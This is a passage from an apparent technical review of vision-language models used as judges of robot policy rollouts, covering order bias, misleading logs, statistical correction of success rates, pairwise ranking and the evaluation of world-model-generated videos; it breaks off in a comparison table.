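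Most of the matched pairs in their benchmark, GridWM-Judge, come from MiniGrid, a simulator in which an agent moves around a grid of squares, picks up keys and opens doors. A planning program produces a successful attempt. The researchers then make a small change to the starting world and replay the same actions. In one pair, the agent picks up a key, unlocks a door and reaches the goal in the original world, but fails in the changed one because the goal is somewhere else. The simulator confirms both outcomes. Since the agent attempts the same actions in both versions, a judge can't get both right only by recognising purposeful behaviour.

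The main measure is the share of pairs in which the judge accepts the success and rejects the failure. A judge that always gives the same answer scores 0%, and one that flips a coin scores 25%.

Zhang and colleagues used 18 pairs to compare two layouts. One presented the key moments to the judge as panels of a single image, and the other as separate numbered images. Each cell below gives the single-image result first, then the separate-image result.

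| Judge | Successes accepted (of 18) | Pairs with both verdicts right (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 → 14 | 4 → 13 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13 → 12 | 12 → 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 12 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |

GPT-4o would look like a poor judge to a laboratory that used the single image and a fairly good one to a laboratory that used separate images. The layout may not fully explain this, because the two versions also differed in prompt wording and run conditions. Separate images are also not reliably better. Across ten models, the share of correct pairs rose for five and stayed the same for the other five, which was not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.063). Qwen3-8B went from accepting most successes to accepting none.

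GPT-5.4 rejected 17 of the 18 successes in both layouts. Its verdicts on them were perfectly consistent, so a test of stability alone would have ranked it first. An earlier paper on the same benchmark, *GridWM-Judge*, also found that the weaker of 13 models appeared stable because they gave nearly the same verdict every time.

GPT-5.4 no longer rejected nearly everything in a larger test. On 442 pairs from a wider range of environments, it accepted 52% of the successes and rejected 63% of the failures. It judged both correctly in 31% of pairs, slightly above the 25% expected from coin flips. Claude Sonnet 4.6 remained extremely strict, accepting 4% of the successes. In a separate test that first showed the judge an example of a successful attempt, GPT-5.4 accepted 72% of 432 successes. Its earlier rejection of nearly everything was therefore specific to one small set of tasks and one way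 of asking.

Zhang and colleagues also changed the presentation in smaller ways, with 1,080 matched comparisons for each change:

| Change | Right verdicts that became wrong | Wrong verdicts that became right | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image noise | 59 | 75 | +1.5 points |
| Colour, contrast and similar adjustments | 46 | 55 | +0.8 points |
| Frames in reverse order | 136 | 92 | −4.1 points |

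Reversing the frames changed whether the verdict was correct in 21% of comparisons, but accuracy fell by only four percentage points because most of the changes cancelled out. An agreement rate alone would therefore have hidden nearly all of them. Some may be ordinary variation between runs, like the variation Zhao and Yang found when they repeated a request. None of the 180 comparisons for individual models and settings remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

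Much of the difficulty seems to come from reading the images. In another test, with 98 pairs, the judge had to infer the goal from a successful example before judging a second attempt. GPT-5.4 got both verdicts right in 47% of pairs when given images and in 77% when given written facts about the state of the world, which did not include the goal or the outcome. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 60% to 93%, and to 99% when given both images and facts. GPT-5.4's gain varied so much between environments that a more cautious analysis could not rule out a gain of zero.

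A grid world makes these controls possible because the simulator records every event exactly. But it omits most of what makes robot recordings hard to judge, including camera noise, unclear contact between gripper and object, and hesitant policies (a planner chooses every action). Zhang and colleagues warn against treating the results as estimates of performance on real robots.

They repeated the main test with 100 pairs in Habitat, a simulator of furnished indoor spaces. GPT-5.4 accepted 28% of successes, rejected 90% of failures, and got both verdicts right in 23% of pairs. Gemini 3 Flash accepted 87% of successes, rejected 57% of failures, and got both right in 47% of pairs. So the weakness isn't confined to grids, although these pairs are also simulated and don't test fine contact between a gripper and an object.

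### The order of two images

A judge can also choose the better of two recordings or images, and the order in which they are presented may affect its choice. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) reports a strong order effect in work on reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards to speed up a robot's learning. A VLM was asked which of two camera images showed the task closer to completion, and its answers were used to calculate those rewards.

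A test of the judge's answers covered every ordered pair of 100 images from each task, or 10,000 comparisons per task. Every pair of different images appeared in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose the first and the second image equally often. Ovis2, an open model with 16 billion parameters, chose the second image in 81% to 94% of comparisons on four simulated tasks.

On the window-opening task, Ovis2 chose the first image only 639 times. A judge that prefers the same image in both orders chooses the first position exactly once per pair, so Ovis2 can have been consistent on at most 639 of the 4,950 pairs of different images, or 13%. Ovis2's accuracy across the four tasks was between 48% and 59%, while always choosing the second image would give 49.5%.

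Qwen3-VL-8B split its choices between the first and second image much more evenly on three tasks in a simulated kitchen. It chose the first image in 54% of comparisons on two tasks and the second image in 56% on the third. Its accuracy was 60% to 75%. Müller and Kudenko used a different prompt for the kitchen tasks, so they can't attribute the improvement to the model alone.

Order effects also appear outside robotics. In *TASTE*, the position of the two designs determined between 44% and 87% of the verdicts, depending on the model. *When the Judge Acts* (2026), a study of image selection, found that a Qwen model chose the first image in 45% of calls, compared with the 28% expected from an unbiased judge. The bias persisted when the researchers changed the labels on the images or asked for a single choice instead of a ranking. Ovis2 favoured the second image and this Qwen model the first,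 so researchers can't correct for order by assuming that every judge favours the same position.

### Remedies and their costs

The standard remedy for order effects is to query the judge twice, swapping the order of the two items. *GenArena* (2026), a method for comparing image generators, does this and records a tie unless the same image wins both times. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) also combines both orders when a model compares two robot videos, and it prompts the model to analyse the second video first.

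Asking about each pair in both orders doubles the number of queries and can leave few usable answers. In *When the Judge Acts*, the Qwen model's choice was the same in every order for 46% of prompts. On those prompts, its advantage over random selection was 0.123, compared with 0.047 over all prompts. For sets of four images, requiring the same choice in four different orders kept only 27.5% of the sets. The models in *TASTE* were 55% to 66% accurate on pairs where order didn't change their answer, which is higher than their overall accuracy but still not good. Swapping the images filters out answers that depend on position, but it doesn't improve the model's ability to tell which image is better.

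To counter misleading logs, Zhao and Yang tried a one-line warning that the log "may be inaccurate; judge from the frames" and a longer "verify" prompt with instructions to describe what visibly changes and use the log only where it matches the frames. The last column shows how much more accurate the judge was on falling clips with an accurate log than with a neutral sentence.

| Judge and prompt | Accuracy with a false log, falling clips | Accuracy with a false log, rising clips | Gain from an accurate log, in points |
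|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, original | 73% | 83% | +11.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, warning | 91% | 94% | −1.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, verify | 88% | 90% | +6.7 |
| Qwen3.7 Flash, original | 58% | 44% | +18.6 |
| Qwen3.7 Flash, warning | 81% | 82% | +12.5 |
| Qwen3.7 Flash, verify | 56% | 70% | +29.2 |

The "verify" results come from a separate run with slightly different baselines. The warning worked better than the "verify" prompt against false logs. With the warning, the progress log overturned only 1 of GPT-6.1 Sol's 91 correct verdicts, down from 32. But the warning also made the judges respond less to accurate logs, and Gemini overcorrected, answering "Rising" less often on falling clips with a false progress log than with a neutral sentence. The "verify" prompt preserved some of Gemini's gain from accurate logs. It also lowered Qwen's accuracy on falling clips with a neutral sentence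 from 78% to 61%, so Qwen's large gain in the table partly reflects a lower baseline.

Leaving the log out works about as well as the warning. From the frames alone, Gemini was right on 89% of falling clips and 95% of rising ones, and Qwen on 78% and 87%. Xu recommends omitting the log when the question is about something visible, as do Zhao and Yang. Omitting it also discards any useful information it contains. Zhao and Yang could not measure that loss because their sentences only restated the definitions of "Rising" and "Falling".

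Asking a judge for a rationale had mixed results. Zhang and colleagues gave two models the same MiniGrid pairs with three prompts: a direct question, a request for a structured verdict, and a request for a structured verdict with a rationale.

| Judge and prompt | Successes accepted | Failures rejected | Pairs with both verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, direct | 83% | 54% | 37% |
| GPT-5.4, structured verdict | 70% | 52% | 27% |
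| GPT-5.4, with rationale | 45% | 88% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, direct | 26% | 94% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, structured verdict | 69% | 82% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with rationale | 52% | 80% | 37% |

Asking for a rationale made GPT-5.4 strict instead of lenient, but the share of correct pairs barely changed, and the difference from the direct prompt was well within the margin of error. Claude improved greatly with the structured verdict but lost about half of that gain when it also had to give a rationale. A laboratory that changes the answer format therefore has to measure both error rates again for each model it uses.

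Sensitivity to the instruction's wording takes the most work to reduce. The dedicated reward models that Jeung and colleagues found steadier require labelled robot recordings and training, which researchers use a general model to avoid. Gumbsch and colleagues' automated instruction search avoids this training, but each run takes 1.5 to 4 hours. It also doesn't make the judge less sensitive to wording, so anyone who later edits the chosen instruction has to test it again.

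## From single verdicts to policy success rates and rankings

Someone who has recorded 500 rollouts usually cares less about any single verdict than about the policy's success rate or which of several policies is best. The judge's mistakes can badly distort success rates without changing the policies' ranking, but sometimes they reverse the ranking too.

### How errors shift a success rate

Suppose a policy truly succeeds in a share p of its attempts, and the judge has recall r and specificity s. The judge correctly accepts a share r of the successes and wrongly accepts a share 1 − s of the failures. On average it therefore reports a success rate of

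q = r × p + (1 − s) × (1 − p)

The researchers behind *OSCAR* measured both error rates for their judge, the August 2025 version of GPT-5. They took 100 clips of real robots from RoboArena, half of them successes and half failures according to the human evaluators, and used the same prompt with which they score generated videos. GPT-5 agreed with the human label on 78 clips. Its recall was 0.66 and its specificity 0.90, so it missed about a third of the successes but rarely accepted a failure. A judge with these error rates would report the following:

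| True success rate | From successes accepted | From failures accepted | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.6% | 9.0% | 15.6% |
| 40% | 26.4% | 6.0% | 32.4% |
| 60% | 39.6% | 4.0% | 43.6% |
| 90% | 59.4% | 1.0% | 60.4% |

*OSCAR* says this judge under-reports success. That is true for good policies, but the table shows that the judge over-reports success for a policy that succeeds in 10% of its attempts. The two kinds of error cancel when the true success rate is (1 − s) / ((1 − s) + (1 − r)), as Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) showed for judges of text in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. For this judge, that rate is about 23%. The policies in the RoboCasa365 benchmark succeeded in 6% to 20% of their attempts, so the judge would over-report success for all of them.

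The judge's errors also shrink the measured gap between two policies' success rates, multiplying it by r + s − 1, which is 0.56 for this judge. Policies with true success rates of 60% and 40% therefore appear 11 percentage points apart instead of 20, and a smaller gap takes more rollouts to detect. With a 5% risk of finding a difference that isn't there and a 20% risk of missing a real one, separating these two policies takes about 97 rollouts per policy using true outcomes and about 294 using GPT-5's verdicts.

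Like GPT-5, the open model Qwen3-VL-32B would narrow the measured gap between policies. In *Keep or Roll Back?* (2026), it had a recall of 0.69 and accepted 8% of failures, which would turn true success rates of 60% and 40% into measured rates of about 45% and 32%. A judge near chance would require an impractical number of rollouts. If recall and specificity are both 0.60, matching the best balanced accuracy on assembly in FailBench's main test, the 20-point gap shrinks to four points and takes about 26 times as many rollouts to detect as with a perfect judge.

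### Correcting the reported rate

If the error rates are known, the formula can be run backwards. Collecting the terms in p gives q = (r + s − 1) × p + (1 − s), and therefore

p = (q + s − 1) / (r + s − 1)

For the reported 43.6%, the correction gives (0.436 − 0.10) / 0.56 = 0.60, the true rate. Epidemiologists have used it since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model judges. The correction fails completely when r + s = 1, because the judge then accepts successes and failures equally often and its verdicts carry no information.

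In practice nobody knows r and s exactly. OSCAR's recall comes from 50 clips, and so does its specificity. Lee, Zeng and colleagues give an approximate variance for the corrected rate:

variance = [ q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × s(1 − s)/m₀ + p² × r(1 − r)/m₁ ] / (r + s − 1)²

Here n is the number of rollouts the judge scored, m₀ the number of labelled failures and m₁ the number of labelled successes. The first term shrinks as the robot runs more rollouts, but the other two shrink only when people label more clips.

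With OSCAR's 50 and 50 clips and unlimited rollouts, their interval formula gives a 95% range of about 45% to 77% for the policy whose true success rate is 60%, and about 26% to 53% for the policy whose true rate is 40%. With only 100 scored rollouts, the range for the 60% policy widens to 38% to 85%. A laboratory that published the corrected figure of 60% without its range would greatly overstate the precision of its estimate.

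The laboratory would have learned more by using the same 100 human labels on the policy's own rollouts. If 60 of those rollouts were successes, the range for the success rate would be about 50% to 69%, and the laboratory would not need a judge. Measuring a judge's error rates on 100 clips is worthwhile only when the laboratory reuses the result for other policies or has already labelled the clips for another reason.

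Choosing carefully which clips to label helps a little. For the 60% policy, about 85% of the remaining uncertainty comes from the recall, so labelling more successes helps more than labelling more failures. Lee, Zeng and colleagues propose labelling about ten clips of each kind first, then using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels between successes and failures.

### Why poor verdicts can still give a good ranking

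The correction isn't needed to decide which of two policies is better, provided the judge has the same recall (r) and specificity (s) for both and r + s is greater than 1. The reported rate then rises whenever the true rate rises, so the policies keep their order. OSCAR's calibration puts r + s − 1 between about 0.40 and 0.72, so an 11-point gap in the reported rates could mean a true gap of 16 to 28 points, but the same policy is ahead across that range.

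Averaging over more rollouts reduces the remaining error, which is due to chance. With OSCAR's error rates, GPT-5 would get about 24% of its verdicts wrong on the 60% policy. With 20 rollouts of each policy, it would fail to rank the 60% policy above the 40% one about 28% of the time, compared with 13% for a judge that made no mistakes. With 200 rollouts of each, it would fail only about 1% of the time, because most of the random errors cancel out even though the individual verdicts are no more accurate.

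A judge can therefore rank policies well and still be a poor choice for deciding whether a particular attempt succeeded. A high correlation between its success rates and the real ones is weak evidence that its individual verdicts are good enough to select training data.

### When the ranking comes out wrong

Averaging doesn't help when the judge makes different mistakes with different policies. For example, policy A might be better than policy B at putting a cup in a sink, but tend to finish with the gripper in front of the cup, so the judge misses many of its successes. Policy B might often leave the cup on the rim, where it looks as if it is in the sink.

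| Hypothetical example | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 60% | 50% |
| Judge's recall | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Judge's specificity | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Reported success rate | 40% | 55% |
| Corrected with the average error rates | 40% | 70% |
| Corrected with each policy's own error rates | 60% | 50% |

The judge rates the worse policy 15 points higher, and more rollouts would only make this wrong ranking look more certain. Correcting both policies with the same average error rates doubles the false lead to 30 points, because the correction widens every gap, including one caused by the judge's errors. Only correcting each policy with its own error rates restores the right order.

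Smaller differences in the judge's error rates between policies can also distort a ranking. If OSCAR's error rates held for a policy with a 60% success rate, a policy with a 50% success rate would get the same score if the judge accepted 21% of its failures instead of 10%. A test on 50 failures can barely distinguish those two acceptance rates.

Such differences appear to occur in robotics. In MolmoSpaces-CommonSense, for example, Gemini 3.1 classified 63% of one policy's rollouts correctly but only 44% of another's. A plausible reason is the difficulty with physical contact that Navasardyan and colleagues found. A policy that never reaches the peg would then get mostly correct verdicts, while one that leaves the peg half inserted would get credit for successes it didn't achieve.

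*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives the clearest demonstration, though with text. Two language models answered exam questions and two others judged the answers. On biology questions, r + s − 1 for one judge was 0.18 with answers from Gemma 3 and 0.53 with answers from Qwen 2.5. For the other judge, it was 0.09 and 0.38. Comparing the two answering models with one shared set of error rates gave a confidently negative difference when the true difference was positive. On mathematics questions, the judges' error rates were more alike across the two models, and the estimates were more reliable.

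Fiedler recommends checking r + s − 1 for each model before sharing a correction between them, but describes a match as necessary but not sufficient. In the cup example, the value is 0.50 for both policies, so this check would not reveal the problem. A robotics laboratory should compare recall and specificity separately, which requires labelled successes and failures from every policy it wants to rank.

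### Correcting many verdicts with a few labels

If each policy needs its own labels anyway, there is a more direct way to use them. Prediction-powered inference combines a small number of trusted labels with a large number of cheap predictions, and takes the average error of the predictions from the cases where both exist. Applied to a robot judge, it would work like this:

estimate = human success rate on the labelled rollouts + λ × (judge's rate on the other rollouts − judge's rate on the labelled rollouts)

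Suppose people label 100 randomly chosen rollouts out of 1,000 and find 60 successes. The judge accepts 46 of the same 100 but only 43% of the remaining 900. The judge is too strict, but equally so in both groups, so the lower rate on the 900 suggests that the labelled sample had a slightly higher success rate than the rest. With λ = 1, the estimate drops from 60% to 57%. The weight λ controls how much the judge's results affect the estimate, and the version called PPI++ chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge is useless, λ is near zero and the human result stays almost unchanged.

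The method doesn't assume that the judge treats all policies alike, because it corrects each policy's verdicts with labels from that policy's own rollouts. However, the labelled rollouts have to be representative of the rest. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that the estimate is biased if they aren't, for instance if people label only rollouts from easier starting positions. The correction that uses recall and specificity still works in that case, as long as both rates are the same for labelled and unlabelled rollouts.

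A few human labels can remove the bias from many verdicts, but they can't make the estimate as precise as thousands of human labels would. With the best choice of λ and an unlimited supply of verdicts, the variance falls by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. *OSCAR* reports a correlation of 0.58 on its balanced set of clips, so the variance would fall by about a third, and 100 human labels combined with the verdicts would be as precise as roughly 150 human labels alone.

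Badithela and colleagues have tested the idea on robots with a method called SureSim, although their predictions come from a physics simulator, not a VLM. They ran a policy on real objects and then on 3D copies of the same objects in simulation, so every real result had a simulated counterpart. They use the average difference within these pairs, which they call the rectifier, to correct the results of many additional simulations that have no matching real trial.

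Their first policy had learned to put a tomato on a plate, and they tested how well it handled other objects. Scores ranged from 0 for no grasp to 1 for complete success. The paired scores had a correlation of 0.72. With 60 paired objects and 700 additional simulated ones, the width of the 90% confidence interval fell from 0.187 to 0.16. They estimated that this saved over 25% of the real trials otherwise needed for an interval that narrow. For a second policy, with a correlation of 0.59, the saving was over 20%.

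When they left out one difficult starting position, the correlation for the second policy fell to about −0.05 and the simulations no longer helped. Even with a useful simulator, running more simulations eventually stopped narrowing the interval, because the remaining uncertainty came from the 60 pairs.

No published study appears to have used prediction-powered inference to correct a VLM's verdicts on robot rollouts. The mathematics carries over easily, but a VLM judge would replace only some of the labelling, whereas a simulator replaces some of the real trials.

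### Comparing rollouts in pairs

A judge can also compare two policies' attempts at the same task and pick the better one, as the human evaluators in RoboArena do. An overly strict standard then applies to both attempts, and a poor camera angle affects both recordings. The comparison can also distinguish between two successes or two failures, which a yes-or-no verdict treats as equal.

To turn the comparisons into a ranking, researchers usually fit the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each policy i a positive strength bᵢ and assumes that

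probability that policy i beats policy j = bᵢ / (bᵢ + bⱼ)

The fitting procedure finds the strengths that make the observed wins and losses most probable. A policy with strength 30 should beat one with strength 20 in 60% of comparisons. The strengths are only relative, so the stronger policy may still fail most of its tasks.

Wang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *R2S-Eval*, used this approach to rank six policies. They built a simulated copy of a two-armed humanoid robot with five-fingered hands and tested it on seven tabletop tasks, such as stacking blocks and setting a fallen cup upright. A VLM first describes each simulated video separately, covering smoothness, continuity, task success and force control. It then sees only the two descriptions and must answer A or B. The researchers tried eight open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and made up to 2,000 comparisons for each pair of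 policies. They also ran the procedure on LIBERO, an existing simulated benchmark.

| Average over eight judges | LIBERO | Copy of the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with success rates | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Correlation of scores with success rates | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Agreement with people on single pairs | 82.9% | 90.9% |

For the copy of the real robot, the success rates come from the physical robot. The paper reports 91.9% agreement for this copy, but the eight results it lists average 90.9%.

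The human comparison is the most informative part. Three people judged 200 pairs in each setting, and their majority vote served as the reference. The VLMs agreed with the majority on 82.9% of pairs overall. Only 67 of the 200 pairs contained one success and one failure, so even if the VLMs got all of those right, they matched the majority on at least 74% of the pairs in which both robots succeeded or both failed. Their judgments evidently reflected something about how well the robot moved. Perfect agreement was not a realistic target, because the three people were unanimous on only about 79% of the pairs.

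The high rank correlation for the real robot is less impressive than it looks, because three of the policies succeeded in 54% to 66% of real attempts and the other three in 2% to 7%. A judge that only separated these two groups and guessed the order within each would have an average rank correlation of 0.77. The eight judges disagreed about the top two policies, X-VLA and π0.5, which were hard to rank because they had similar real success rates (65.7% and 63.6%). Qwen3-VL-32B rated X-VLA higher, with a strength of 34.5 against 28.0 for π0.5, while Qwen3-VL-4B rated π0.5 higher, with 34.4 against 25.5 for X-VLA.

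Wang and colleagues report confidence intervals less than two points wide on this scale, yet changing the judge moved X-VLA's strength by nine points. The intervals reflect variation across comparisons by the same judge, but not the judge's own bias. On LIBERO, all eight judges produced the same final ranking, which differed from the ranking by success rate. Wang and colleagues attribute one of the reversals to better execution by the policy that moved up. That may be right, but the eight judges could also share a bias that adding more judges of the same kind wouldn't reveal.

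The judges still picked the same video in 91.5% of cases after A and B were swapped, with a slight preference for A when the two were nearly tied. Randomly assigning videos to the two positions should cancel most of that preference. But the swap test reused the written descriptions, so it measured only whether the order of two texts mattered. That may be why the result is so much better than Ovis2's, which came from comparing two images.

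R2S-Eval also leaves some doubt about when the VLM is needed. The simulator's own rules already gave success rates within 2.1 percentage points of the real ones on average, and the same overall ranking. The VLM adds the information about quality. The procedure also requires human work, since the researchers first recorded 3,525 demonstrations by remote control and trained a separate simulated version of each policy.

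*RobotArena ∞* (Jangir, Zhang et al., 2025) turns videos from existing robot datasets into simulated scenes, instead of building each scene by hand, and tests six policies in them. People made 8,749 pairwise comparisons through an online work platform, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gave each frame a progress score from 0 to 100. The researchers averaged these scores over the last 30% of the frames.

The ranking from Gemini's scores matched the human ranking exactly. Six policies can be ordered in 720 ways, so the match is very unlikely to be luck. But besides the video, Gemini's prompt included the positions of the objects, the robot's movements and which things were touching, all taken from the simulator. Jangir and colleagues found that Gemini's scores followed human scores more closely with such information than with images alone, so a laboratory with only a camera may not get the same result.

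A policy could also score well for the wrong reason. In scenes built from one of the datasets, the policy Octo scored well above most of the others. It had just lowered its arm onto the table, where the target object happened to be, while the other policies moved around more and failed. Averaging over many rollouts doesn't remove this advantage if the same scene keeps producing it.

Agreement with human judgments of simulated videos also does not show that the ranking holds for physical robots. Jangir and colleagues checked this on one task, putting a carrot on a plate, with three of the six policies. Two succeeded in both simulation and reality, and Octo failed in both.

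## Judging videos generated by world models

RobotArena ∞ tests policies in a physics simulator instead of a real kitchen. A world model can replace the simulator. It learns from robot recordings to generate video of what a robot's actions would lead to.

Suppose a researcher wants to test a robot policy without moving a robot, starting from a photograph of a cup beside a sink. The policy receives the photograph and chooses its next movements, and the world model generates the frames that should follow. The policy then responds to those frames, and the loop repeats until time runs out. A VLM receives the resulting video and judges whether the cup ended up in the sink. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye et al., 2026) generated 4,186 rollouts from eight policies this way with about 100 hours of GPU time, or less than a minute and a half per rollout.

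Some systems, including *OSCAR* and the earlier WorldEval, give the world model actions recorded in advance instead of having the policy react to the generated images. OSCAR's actions come from real rollouts, so each generated video can be compared with a real recording. This is a good test of a world model, but it saves no robot time on a new policy, because someone has to run that policy on a robot to get the actions. Replay also hides the errors that can occur when a policy reacts to inaccurate images, such as moving the arm to the wrong place because the world model drew a cup there.

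### Errors in the video and errors in the verdict

The verdict can be wrong about the real robot either because the video shows the wrong outcome or because the judge misreads it. Wan and colleagues use the term "outcome preservation" when a generated rollout ends in the same success or failure as the real one would have.

Two errors can also produce a correct verdict. If the robot would have delivered the cup but the video shows the cup falling, a judge that overlooks the fall will correctly record a success. Over many rollouts, the errors may offset each other in the success rate or push it in the same direction. These invented examples use two policies with true success rates of 60% and 20%:

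| World model | Judge | Reported rate, 60% policy | Reported rate, 20% policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always shows the right outcome | Makes no mistakes | 60% | 20% |
| Shows half of the failures as successes | Makes no mistakes | 80% | 60% |
| Shows half of the failures as successes | Misses a quarter of the successes it sees | 60% | 45% |
| Shows half of the failures as successes | Accepts half of the failures it sees | 90% | 80% |

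In the third row, the reported success rate for the better policy equals its real rate, even though 30 of every 100 verdicts are wrong about whether the real robot succeeds. With the same world model and judge, the weaker policy's reported rate is more than twice its real rate. A correct success rate for one policy is therefore poor evidence that either the videos or the verdicts are accurate.

The order of the two policies survives in every row, but the gap between them shrinks from 40 points to as little as 10. Let a be the share of real successes that the world model shows as successes, and b the share of real failures that it shows as failures. If the judge's recall r and specificity s depend only on the outcome in the video, then

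measured gap = true gap × (a + b − 1) × (r + s − 1)

For OSCAR's judge, the last factor is 0.56. If the world model showed the right outcome for 80% of successes and 80% of failures, a true 20-point gap would shrink to less than 7 points.

The formula also assumes that a and b are the same for every policy. This is risky because some kinds of movement appear much more often than others in a world model's training data.

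### From real recordings to generated ones

Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) presented the system now known as WorldGym in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*. They first tested their judge, GPT-4o, on real recordings of the RT-1 robot. It recognised 81% of the successes and labelled very few failures as successes, which gives a balanced accuracy of about 0.9. On recordings from the LIBERO simulator, it recognised 95% of the successes.

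WorldGym then used GPT-4o to judge generated videos, a use that the RT-1 test does not validate. Objects in the generated videos sometimes disappear or turn into something else when the robot handles them. This never happens in real recordings, so the RT-1 test couldn't measure how GPT-4o responds to it. The test also involved no world model, so it didn't measure whether the generated videos show the right outcomes.

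To check the whole system, Quevedo and colleagues ran the OpenVLA policy in both LIBERO and WorldGym. They also tested versions with random noise added to the policy's actions.

| Policy and tasks | Success rate in LIBERO | Success rate in WorldGym |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, spatial tasks | 91% | 69% |
| OpenVLA, object tasks | 72% | 56% |
| OpenVLA, goal tasks | 56% | 28% |
| OpenVLA, long tasks | 47% | 16% |
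| OpenVLA with slight noise, all tasks | 9% | 50% |
| OpenVLA with moderate noise, all tasks | 6% | 28% |
| OpenVLA with heavy noise, all tasks | 0% | 12% |

GPT-4o makes too few errors on ordinary recordings to explain these differences. If the videos of the long tasks were accurate, a judge that recognises 95% of successes would report a success rate of at least 45%, not 16%. Either the videos showed the wrong outcomes or GPT-4o was much worse at judging generated video, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

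Quevedo and colleagues attribute the noisy policies' inflated scores to the world model, which they think generates false successes when the actions are unlike those in its training data. That data included OpenVLA's rollouts in LIBERO without the noise.

The conclusion that WorldGym preserves the ranking of policies holds among the three noisy versions of OpenVLA, but not when the original is included. The original has an average success rate of about 67% in LIBERO and 42% in WorldGym, while the slightly noisy version gets 9% and 50%. WorldGym therefore ranks a policy that nearly always fails above one that usually succeeds. The 50% figure has a standard error of 15 points, so the order might change in another run, but a true gap of more than 55 points has disappeared. A laboratory testing a new policy could face the same problem, since new policies often move in ways that the world model's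 training data doesn't cover.

### Changing only the world model

The score can change substantially even when the robot's actions stay the same. In *Remembering What Matters for Long-Horizon Robotic World Models*, Wu, Shao and colleagues (2026) ran the same world model either with all the frames it had generated so far or with only the original scene and the most recent frames. The two videos in each pair had the same starting images, actions and random seed.

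On the RT-1 data, dropping the older frames raised the average VLM score from 28.1 to 71.9. On three other datasets, the score rose by eight or nine points. These scores cover motion and interaction quality as well as task progress, so they aren't success rates. But anyone who used them to measure the policy would have credited the policy with an improvement in the world model.

A better world model can also bring a VLM's scores closer to the results of real trials. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, Scardecchia and Yang (2026) trained world models with an internal image representation that makes the next frame easier to predict. This raised the correlation between a VLM's scores and real results by up to 0.45 compared with standard training on the same budget.

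### RoboWorld's scoring procedure

Jeon and colleagues designed their scoring to give a policy credit for what it achieves before the video breaks down. RoboWorld generates three views at once, two from fixed cameras and one from a camera on the robot's wrist. GPT-4o receives one frame per second of a 30-second rollout, in two segments of 15 frames. It scores each segment separately, and the higher score counts. If the first segment is a success, GPT-4o doesn't score the second. The rubric has six levels:

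| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | The robot completes the task |
| 4 | The robot handles the right object but doesn't finish, or the video breaks down while it is handling the object |
| 3 | The video breaks down as the robot makes contact |
| 2 | The robot moves near the object without handling it |
| 1 | The video breaks down as the robot approaches the object |
| 0 | Anything else |

A yes-or-no judge would record a failure whenever an object vanished from the gripper, even if the policy had made no mistake. The rubric avoids that, but its score is no longer an estimate of the success rate, because a robot that would have dropped the cup can get a 4 if the video glitches before the drop.

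Jeon and colleagues prompt GPT-4o to judge success from the fixed cameras and to use the wrist camera only to detect faults in the video. When they let it judge success from all three views, the rank correlation with RoboArena's real-world leaderboard fell from 0.970 to 0.862. They attribute this to the wrist camera moving quickly and being close to the point of contact, where generated images contain the most faults. Replacing the rubric with a success-or-failure verdict lowered the correlation from 0.970 to 0.922.

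With eight policies, swapping two adjacent policies in the ranking changes the correlation by about 0.024, so the wrist camera's effect is equivalent to four or five swaps and the rubric's to two. The wrist-camera finding applies to generated video, but a close view of the gripper could well help the judge in a real recording.

Jeon and colleagues also had people score about 100 of the generated rollouts. GPT-4o's scores averaged about one point higher than theirs, and it gave some rollouts a 4 or 5 when almost nothing in the scene had changed. A correlation can't reveal this kind of bias, because adding a point to every policy's score doesn't change the correlation. Keeping the higher of a rollout's two segment scores probably contributes to the bias. For example, a judge that wrongly accepts 10% of failed segments at random will accept 19% of rollouts in which both segments fail.

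### Faulty videos and reference recordings

Other researchers give the judge different instructions about faults in the video. *World-Gymnast* (2026) tells GPT-4o in the prompt that the video was generated by a video prediction model and "may contain some artifacts". GPT-4o then has to decide whether a missing cup, for example, is a fault in the video or a failure by the robot. OSCAR's prompt doesn't mention that the video is generated.

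*WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead shows the judge five frames from a recording of a correct execution, followed by five frames of the generated rollout. The judge mainly compares the final frames. The prompt tells it to tolerate deformed objects and shifts in colour, but to reject a rollout if the robot uses the wrong arm, handles the wrong object or leaves the scene in a clearly different state.

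The reference shows the judge what a completed task looks like, which the task instruction may leave unclear. But someone must first record a success for the task, and the judge may reject a policy that finishes in a different but acceptable way, for example by putting the cup at the other end of the sink. Telling the judge to tolerate deformed objects is also risky, because a deformed object may be the only visible sign that the world model is no longer simulating events correctly.

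Shang and colleagues tested the method on five policies of varying ability, which they made by training π0.5 on between 10% and 100% of their data. The resulting success rates correlated strongly with those from the RoboTwin simulator when the world model was CtrlWorld, and more weakly when it was Cosmos-Predict 2.5. Both world models gave consistently higher success rates than the simulator. Shang and colleagues suspect that the world models had partly overfitted to successful recordings, but a judge that is too tolerant would also raise the success rates.

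### Agreement with real rankings

The strongest evidence comes from comparisons with RoboArena, where people evaluated the policies on real robots.

| | *OSCAR* | Jeon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | 7 | 8 |
| Generated rollouts | 455 | 4,186 |
| Robot's actions | Replayed from real rollouts | Chosen by the policy in response to the video |
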